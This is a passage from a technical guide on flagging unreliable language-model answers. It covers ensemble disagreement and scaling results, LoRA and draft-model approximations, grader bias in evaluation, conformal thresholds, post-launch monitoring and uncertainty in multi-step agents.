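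Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models for each language pair and six speech recognition models, each from a different random initialization. They ranked the outputs by uncertainty and measured how well the ranking identified the bad ones, on a scale where 0% is uninformative and 100% is perfect.

| Task | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 45.8% | 28.9% |
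| Translation, English to French | 39.0% | 32.4% |
| Speech, clearly read books | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Speech, recorded meetings | 66.8% | 63.5% |

Total uncertainty was better at finding errors in every case. It also worked much better when computed from the probabilities of the chosen tokens than from the entropy at each step, which reached only 28.1% for German. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so entropy is often high even when the translation is correct.

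For translation, disagreement detected unfamiliar inputs better than total uncertainty did. When the English-to-German models were given French sentences, they often copied them into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower on French than on English, and its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.22, far worse than chance. The AUROC for disagreement was 0.80. For speech, the two scores detected unfamiliar recordings about equally well, although total uncertainty did slightly better on the recorded meetings.

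### Flagging short and long answers

These results suggest using both scores. For a short answer, the procedure is:

1. Generate an answer with the ensemble or with its best member.
2. Run the question and the answer through every member and record the probability of each answer token.
3. Compute the total uncertainty and the disagreement.
4. Flag the answer if either score exceeds its threshold.

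The user chooses both thresholds on labelled questions. Ten candidate values for each make 100 combinations, so a guarantee on selective risk requires either correcting for all 100 combinations or computing the bound on a separate set of questions. If the members' token probabilities aren't available, each member can generate its own answer to the question, and the score is the share of members whose answer differs in meaning.

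In a long answer, averaging over all tokens can hide disagreement at the few that matter. If the members disagree by 0.6 nats at two tokens out of 200 and not at all elsewhere, the average is 0.006. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, average only the 7% of tokens with the most disagreement. In the example above, that is 14 tokens, and the score becomes 0.086. They use the score to steer a model towards unexplored solutions to mathematical problems rather than to find errors, and they describe the 7% as a heuristic, so someone flagging answers should tune it. Another option is to split the answer into claims, score each one separately and mark the doubtful ones.

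### How much of the missing knowledge shows up as disagreement

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how disagreement between ensemble members changes with model size. They used 72 ensembles of public models, whose members had 7 million to 671 billion weights, and a family of small models they trained themselves. The members of some ensembles differed only in their random seed, while other ensembles combined different releases from one developer.

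Their analysis starts from the log-loss on the next token. Some of this loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. The rest is reducible, and it splits into two parts:

average member's loss − irreducible loss = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − irreducible loss)

The first bracket, the visible part, is the improvement from combining the members, and it is zero if they all make the same predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the predictions by averaging log-probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1, so the visible part can be computed from the predictions without the right answers. The second bracket, the invisible part, is the error that remains after combining, including whatever the members all get wrong because of their limited size or shared data. This split resembles the earlier one between variance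 and bias for numerical predictions.

The Delphi models, a public family with three training runs at each size, show how the two parts change. The figures are in nats per byte of text and are based on an assumed irreducible loss of 0.334. The visible part is adjusted to estimate its value for a very large ensemble.

| Weights per member | Reducible loss | Visible part | Invisible part | Visible share |
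|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14% |

Disagreement between the models roughly halved, while the gaps in their learning that produced no disagreement fell by two thirds. Disagreement therefore reflected a larger share of what the models had failed to learn. In all the ensembles whose members differed only in their seed, that share was between 5% and 15%.

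Across model families, disagreement falls roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part falls faster in every family. The table shows the fall that the fitted exponents imply for each tenfold increase in size, and extrapolates the visible share to models with a trillion weights. The ranges come from using different estimates of the irreducible loss.

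| Family | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part | Visible share at a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 37% | 53% | 20% (11–25%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 31% | 42% | 17% (10–20%) |
| Pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 24% | 47% | 33% (17–42%) |
| Small models that read single bytes | 17% | 32% | 13% (10–14%) |

Whether the visible share grows with model size depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on the same text. If the irreducible loss were zero, the visible share would shrink as models grew in all four public families they checked. The trend changes direction at an irreducible loss between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family, so the share grows with model size throughout their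 estimated range. The fall in disagreement doesn't depend on this estimate.

Disagreement that reveals only a small share of the uncertainty can still be useful for flagging, as long as it is higher where the model is more likely to be wrong. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a stronger model's predictions as the truth and tried to predict how far the ensemble's members were from them at each token. For the largest Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54% of the variance in this gap, while a single model's entropy explained 10%. For the Pythia models, the figures were 35% and 27%, but for the small byte-level models, entropy was better at every size. The results are encouraging for larger models, but the test covered next-token prediction on web text, not whether answers are correct. The stronger model in the Qwen test was also a Qwen model, so any mistakes it shared with the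 pair weren't counted.

These results also bear on whether one larger language model would do as well as an ensemble, as Abe and colleagues argued for image classifiers. On ordinary text, most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with the same total budget, though the gap generally narrowed as the models got larger. The fitted laws predict that two Pythia models would have a lower loss than one of twice the size only at about 3 trillion weights each, or possibly far more. On specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where members disagree more, some ensembles already had a lower loss than the single model.

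### Disagreement that collapses in wide networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reported that disagreement between ensemble members collapses as networks grow. Kirsch first considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If single networks' probabilities for an answer have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 16 have a standard deviation of only 0.05. With large enough groups, every group makes the same prediction, although the networks inside each group still differ.

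Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten small digit classifiers, the networks disagreed less as they became wider, while accuracy hardly changed. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and the experiments included no language models.

The two findings are compatible. Kirsch measured the amount of disagreement, which also fell in language models. The visible share is that amount relative to the error, and it rose because the error fell faster. A disagreement threshold chosen for one model size will therefore flag too few answers from a larger model.

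Lower disagreement between models does not always make them worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. As Kirsch's digit classifiers grew wider, they disagreed less but became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by finding ten different sub-networks within one wide network. But the entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was worse at detecting the clothing than the softmax entropy of the original network.

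### The diversity lost by late branching

Late branching trains one model part of the way and then continues with several copies, each of which sees the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested it on byte-level models with up to 170 million weights. They compared the disagreement between a model and its branch with that between two separate runs. If the branch starts after b of T units of training data,

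share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

The saving in training is the shared fraction times (M − 1)/M, since only one model has to do the shared part.

| Shared fraction of training | Disagreement lost | Training saved, two members | Training saved, five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% | 72% |

Late branching is therefore a poor tradeoff for a pair, since branching halfway saves a quarter of the training but loses nearly two thirds of the disagreement. The formula comes from one original run and one comparison run at each size, with branches at 0.5% to 62.5% of training, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula must fail for very late branches, because a branch at the very end would be an identical copy and lose all the disagreement, not the 86% that the formula predicts.

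### LoRA ensembles

Adapters trained on a finished model resemble very late branches, except that most weights can't change. To measure the effect of this restriction, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their models after 62.5% of training and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. The adapters in a pair disagreed a quarter to a half as much as full-parameter branches from the same point. Because those branches already disagree less than separate runs, this is roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between separate runs. Raising the rank of the adapters increased their disagreement, but even at a rank of half the model's width, they disagreed less than half as much as full-parameter branches. Different optimizer settings for adapters and full-parameter branches may explain some of the gap.

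According to *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), Mühlematter and others found that LoRA ensembles kept much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of deep ensembles while using a fraction of the computing resources. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this work used classification tasks and compared LoRA ensembles with other models fine-tuned from one shared base. In that comparison, adapters can look diverse even if they have little of the variety that separate pretraining would provide.

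Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each token's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. An ensemble of adapters can therefore correct the overconfidence that fine-tuning introduced without revealing which facts the base model got wrong.

This would explain why disagreement among the five adapters of Taparia and colleagues, which differed only in their random seed, failed to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. The test was also coarse, because each adapter gave a single answer without random sampling, so the score changed only if an adapter switched to a different answer. Comparing the probabilities that the adapters assign to the same answer would also detect smaller differences, and is worth trying before giving up on an existing set of adapters.

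Adapters can also lose their diversity during training. Riaz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five adapters together on Qwen3-8B, with every adapter learning from the same outputs. The adapters converged within two to three epochs, and their disagreement score fell below 0.001. Adding a loss term that rewards adapters for responding to different features of the input kept disagreement 1,000 to 10,000 times higher.

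Disagreement forced by training may be a poor measure of what a model doesn't know. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a late branch for disagreeing with its parent, disagreement more than doubled, but the members' predictions got worse by nearly as much as disagreement rose, so the ensemble's loss barely changed. A user who adds such a reward should check that it raises the AUROC on labelled questions as well as disagreement.

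### Small draft models that imitate an ensemble

Some systems speed up a large language model with a small draft model, which proposes several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom et al., 2026) uses several draft models to estimate how much an ensemble of large models would disagree. The large model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the main drafts were six copies of Llama 3.2 3B.

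1. Generate four answers to each training question with the large model.
2. Divide these answers into separate portions and train the drafts on different ones, so that the drafts don't all learn the same thing.
3. Train one more model to imitate the average prediction of many slightly altered versions of the large model.
4. At each token of a new answer, add the disagreement among the drafts to the KL divergence between their average prediction and that of the model from step 3.

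The second term in step 4 accounts for the drafts being wrong as a group. Without it, the estimated uncertainty would be low whenever the small models agreed with each other, even if they disagreed with the large model.

On grade-school maths problems, training the drafts this way cut the error in the estimated uncertainty by 38% compared with untrained drafts. It also lowered the calibration error from 7.6% to 5.8%, but it didn't improve the detection of wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones, and 0.782 with a method that ran altered versions of the large model three times.

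The method doesn't always take less computation either. Three passes through the large model use 24 billion weights per token. Six draft models with 3 billion weights each, plus one pass through the large model, use 26 billion. With 1-billion-weight drafts, the total is 14 billion and the AUROC is 0.778. Park and colleagues describe the added computation as negligible because the drafts are already running, but speeding up a model requires only one draft.

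A more basic limit is that the "true" uncertainty in this experiment comes from a reference ensemble that Park and colleagues created by adding random noise to one trained model, so its members share that model's gaps in knowledge. If the large model always gives 15 as the number of games Matija Radović played, the draft models learn to give that answer too.

### Whether models from different developers err independently

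Released models can be combined into an ensemble without further training. They differ in training data, architecture and fine-tuning method, and earlier results suggest that this variety helps. Hamidieh and colleagues improved error detection on SimpleQA by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared fewer than a tenth of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently.

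Neither result shows that the models' errors are independent. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can all learn the same false statement if many websites repeat it. Models can also fail together after training. When Hu and Su put several models under the same conversational pressure, the models' probabilities shifted towards the same wrong answer. The scaling results don't settle whether errors are independent, because both models in each pair of different releases came from the same developer. The two DeepSeek models in one pair even shared their early training.

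Models inevitably make some errors on the same questions, because some questions are hard for all of them. Flagging depends on how often two models give the same wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a user accepts an answer only when both agree.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Both right | Answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
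| Independent errors | 40 | 10 | 640 | 650 | 1.5% |
| Overlapping errors | 120 | 100 | 720 | 820 | 12.2% |

Models with overlapping errors agree more often, so the system looks better if judged only by its acceptance rate. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to tell whether errors overlap, and the user should repeat the count of shared errors for each pair of models and each subject.

Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens, so averaging their predictions token by token doesn't work. The user can still compute each model's probability for the whole answer and divide its logarithm by the number of characters instead of tokens. The models may differ greatly in quality, and an ensemble can do worse than its best member, so it often makes sense to keep the strongest model's answer and use the others only to decide whether to flag it.

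## Testing and maintaining a system that flags answers

A threshold that worked in a published experiment can fail on other questions, so anyone who flags answers has to test the system on their own data. The work goes in this order:

1. Define an error and estimate its cost.
2. Collect labelled cases from real use and divide them at random into three portions.
3. Choose a score that the available access to the model allows, comparing candidates on the first portion.
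4. Set the threshold on the second portion.
5. Measure the result on the third portion.
6. Monitor the system in use.

How readily a system should flag answers depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. Suppose a check costs $2 and an unnoticed error costs $50. If the checker finds every error, a check pays for itself when the answer has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. If the checker finds only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 5%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule, learning to defer, which passes a case to an expert only when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The most uncertain answers are not always the best ones to send, because the expert may not know the answer either.

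The labelled cases should be a random sample of real questions. Complaints and flagged answers are easier to collect, but they overrepresent the errors that people or the flag already notice. For measuring the share of errors the flag catches, the number of errors in the sample matters more than its total size. If 8% of answers are wrong, a test portion of 500 contains about 40 errors, and if the flag catches 75% of them, that catch rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If 1% are wrong, there are about five errors, and the standard error at the same catch rate is 19 points.

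### What each level of access permits

Each row of the table adds to the scores in the rows above it.

| Access | Scores | Conformal prediction | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, sample agreement, discrete semantic entropy | Yes | No | Compare answers from several services |
| Token probabilities | Log-probability, token entropy, semantic entropy, P(True) | Yes | No | Compare answers from several services |
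| Weights | Classifiers on internal activations | Yes | Yes, but only as a perturbation test if the model was trained without it | Have several released models score the same answer |
| Weights and a training budget | Spread over Bayesian adapters | Yes | Yes, after fine-tuning with dropout | Train adapters, late branches or separate models |

Conformal prediction is possible at every level of access to the model because it needs only a score and labelled cases. More access doesn't guarantee a better flag, so the comparison should include scores that take little compute, even when the weights are available. Combining scores can also help. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* and found that simply averaging several of them can work very well.

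### How many flags are real errors

Suppose a system flags 75% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers from a model that gets 8% wrong and for 10,000 from a better model that gets 1% wrong.

| | 8% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 600 | 75 |
| Right answers flagged | 920 | 990 |
| Total flags | 1,520 | 1,065 |
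| Share of flags that are real errors | 39% | 7% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The flag separates right from wrong answers equally well in both columns. The share of flagged answers that are real errors falls because right answers now outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even if only a small percentage of right answers are flagged by mistake, they outnumber the flagged errors.

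A better model therefore raises the cost of finding each error. At $2 a check, that cost is about $5 with the first model and $28 with the second. Checking the second model's flagged answers is worthwhile if a missed error costs $50, but not if it costs $20. Checkers who find nothing wrong with 13 out of 14 answers may also start to approve them without reading carefully. Still, the flag saves most of the work, because finding one error by checking the second model's answers at random would take 100 checks.

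For 39% of flagged answers to still be wrong at the lower error rate, the system could flag only about 1.2% of correct answers, instead of 10%. The threshold required to do this would catch fewer errors.

The figures in the second column are based on an unchanged catch rate of 75%. That may be too high, because the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that more of a better model's errors repeat in every sample, so semantic entropy misses them. If the catch rate fell to 40%, only 4% of flagged answers would be wrong.

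### Errors in the grading

Grading by hand is slow, so most tests use an automatic grader, whose mistakes can change which uncertainty score looks best. ROUGE-L, a common choice, measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared it with grading by GPT-4o mini. On Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

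People also graded 200 of these answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the language model disagreed. The human graders agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's error labels and 74% of the language model's.

ROUGE-L often penalizes long answers. Suppose the reference answer is "25" and an answer counts as right if it scores at least 0.3, the threshold used in that comparison. The answer "25" scores 1, but "Matija Radović played 25 games for Hofstra" scores 0.25 and counts as wrong. The log-probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so using it to flag answers appears to detect errors when it is only detecting long answers.

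In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a shared bias of this kind distorts AUROC rankings. They tested eight scores with seven graders, using four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the grader measured word overlap, but came last when the grader was a language model. Length is a useful baseline in any test. If it does nearly as well as the chosen score, the grader needs checking before anyone trusts the result.

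*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that random grading errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but, with enough data, leave the ranking of scores unchanged. If half of all answers are wrong and the grader mislabels 10% at random, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The effect is much larger when wrong answers are rare. If only 8% of answers are wrong, the same rate of mislabelling lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.63, because most of the answers graded wrong are actually right.

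That grader would also report an error rate of 16.4% instead of 8%. A team that knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the rate:

true error rate = (measured rate − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of right answers graded wrong and b is the share of wrong answers graded wrong. In the example, (0.164 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. If the grader is poor, a and b are close together, and small errors in estimating either one change the result a lot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns that applying one model's correction to another can reverse their ranking.

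The prompt given to a language model judge can also bias its grading. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example gradings in the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. When most examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one question set rose by 26.8 percentage points. An equal skew towards rejection had no comparable effect. A lenient judge accepts wrong answers during calibration, so the resulting threshold lets too many through.

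Researchers can also make a score look good by choosing a convenient grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 scores and heuristics using the average over several judges, and the lowest token probability in the answer was among the top three in 12.5% of cases. When they used the grader that suited it best, it was among the top three in 50% of cases. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the random variation compared with one judge. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, so people should also grade a random sample of the test portion.

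### Thresholds that miss their target on new data

A threshold chosen for its results on the test data will look better than it is, so the third portion has to stay unused until the end. If a team changes the score or the threshold after seeing the test results, it needs new test cases.

A threshold tuned on separate data can still miss its target error rate. Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met an error target on calibration questions. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, entropy-based scores gave test error rates well above the strict targets. A team that promises an error rate needs the binomial bound on selective risk described earlier, not just the observed rate.

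The gap grows when calibration and test questions differ. Bakman and colleagues used 500 questions from one of three sources to set thresholds meant to catch a target share of Llama 3 8B's errors. They then tested the thresholds on 1,000 trivia questions. The table shows the average gap between the target share and the share caught, in percentage points.

| Score | Calibrated on trivia | Calibrated on search questions | Calibrated on maths |
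|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

P(True) and semantic entropy were equally reliable when the calibration and test questions matched, but P(True) was far less reliable after calibration on maths. Testing only on matching questions would have missed this difference.

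Bakman and colleagues also found that adding typing errors or earlier conversation to the prompts usually did little harm, but telling the model to answer confidently made several scores worse at ranking answers, especially those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. An ordinary change to a chatbot's instructions is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

### Benchmarks that compare scores

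Published benchmarks can help narrow the candidate scores. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared nearly 30 scores on question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking. Their main measure, which Malinin and Gales also used, is 0 when the uncertainty ranking is random and 1 when it is perfect. The table gives results by answer length for two open models, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 12 billion.

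| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Similarity between sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.14 |

For very short answers, the probability from a single pass worked best, so drawing ten samples was unnecessary. Comparing samples was clearly better for longer answers. Length may not be the only reason, since the shortest answers came largely from multiple-choice questions and the longer ones from other tasks. Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar images well but was poor at detecting wrong text. P(True) also failed, possibly because the models were small.

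In most languages, the best score for individual claims in biographies was claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether the model's alternative tokens would change the claim's meaning. On English biographies by Mistral 7B, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the claim's plain probability. GPT-4 graded the claims, and its grades matched human labels on 98% of a sample in English but only 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

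The benchmark included no dropout, ensemble or conformal method. Vashurin and colleagues call ensembles a very strong but computationally demanding baseline for classification. Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues report in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2026) that the software behind the benchmark has since grown to include more than 40 methods.

### Averages that hide weak topics

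A model can do well overall but little better than guessing in one subject. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 four-option clinical questions from 11 specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B got 93% right in clinical psychology but only 31% in speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%.

Semantic entropy was the best score overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.661 for the average token log-probability. A score that needs only one generation reached 0.793, but it has to be trained on labelled answers. It uses the length of the model's written reasoning, the number of questions in that reasoning and how often the word "Wait" appears.

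A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its flags worked. In obstetrics, Llama 3.2 3B got only about half of the questions right, yet its semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's.

Testoni and Calixto also built conformal prediction sets for three models on the six more common specialties, with a coverage target of 90%. The lowest and highest figures are for individual specialties or question types.

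| Model | Overall coverage | Lowest | Highest | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2% | 94.3% | 1.40 |

OpenBioLLM met the target overall but missed it for infectious diseases and for questions about definitions. Some of this variation could be due to chance, because no specialty had more than 145 questions. Llama missed the target in every group, which is harder to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that the method built its sets from 20 sampled responses, so it may have been unable to include a correct option that Llama never sampled.

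Neither benchmark tested dropout or ensembles, so they don't compare the three methods on language model answers. They show that a team should report results for each topic as well as the average. If one topic has a much higher error rate among unflagged answers, the team can give it a stricter threshold or send all its answers to a person.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the system is running, checkers label the flagged answers, but those labels don't reveal the errors that the flag missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers as well makes it possible to estimate how many there are. In the example with 8% errors, checkers find 600 errors among the flagged answers. If a sample of 300 unflagged answers contains seven errors, the estimated error rate among unflagged answers is 2.3%, which implies about 200 missed errors and a catch rate of 75%. Because the sample is small, the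 true catch rate could plausibly be from 60% to 88%. Pooling several weeks of samples narrows this range.

The random sample also helps to explain changes in the flags. If the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 39% to 7%, the flag may have become worse or the model may have improved. The model has probably improved if the error rate among unflagged answers has also fallen, but if that rate has risen, the flag is missing more errors.

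The share of answers flagged is a useful early warning because it can be measured without labels. With 10,000 answers a day, chance moves a flag rate of 15.2% by about 0.4 percentage points, so a jump to 17% is worth investigating. A stable flag rate is weaker evidence that the system still works, since a model can start making confident errors without triggering more flags.

### Agents that take many steps

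An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine and using each result in later steps. An agent asked to calculate Matija Radović's average points per game might open another player's page by mistake, then copy the figures and divide them correctly. The later steps would look certain because the model carried them out well, but the result would be wrong.

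*UProp* (2025) adds the uncertainty an agent inherits from its earlier decisions to the uncertainty of its current one. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) extends the idea to several agents that read each other's output, tracking uncertainty along the network of messages between them.

A single score for the whole run has to combine the uncertainties of its steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ways to do this, including adding the step uncertainties, multiplying the step probabilities and taking the least certain step. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success and all must succeed, multiplying gives the run a 67% chance of success, but this is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently.

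Lin and colleagues show with a coin toss that calibrated steps are not enough. If two steps both succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance of success and so does the whole run. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run always fails. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

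If two steps each have a 90% chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, rather than the 81% given by multiplying. In a simulated household where agents carried out tasks, Lin and colleagues found positive correlations for both models they tested, and multiplying understated the success rate after the first few steps. In chains of linked questions, only one of four conditions showed a correlation, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Multiplying also assumes that a failed step ruins the run, but many agents can retry.

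Dependence between steps also affects conformal thresholds. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the steps within a run aren't exchangeable. Whole runs on randomly chosen tasks can be exchangeable, so 100 runs of 20 steps give 100 calibration cases, not 2,000. A team can compute one score per run at a fixed point, such as step 10, and set the threshold using earlier runs that also reached that step. Few runs may reach the later steps, so thresholds there need a larger collection of runs.

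Pooling all steps can hide overconfidence near the end of a run, because low confidence early in the run can cancel it out. Lin and colleagues found this late overconfidence in runs of up to 50 steps. They also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is therefore an easy baseline to compute for any agent score.

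An agent can also respond to its own uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use an uncertainty score to decide when to call a tool or look for more information. Whether to interrupt an agent depends on how easily a mistake can be undone as well as how likely it is. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person is not. A team can set a stricter threshold before irreversible actions, when a check can still prevent the damage.
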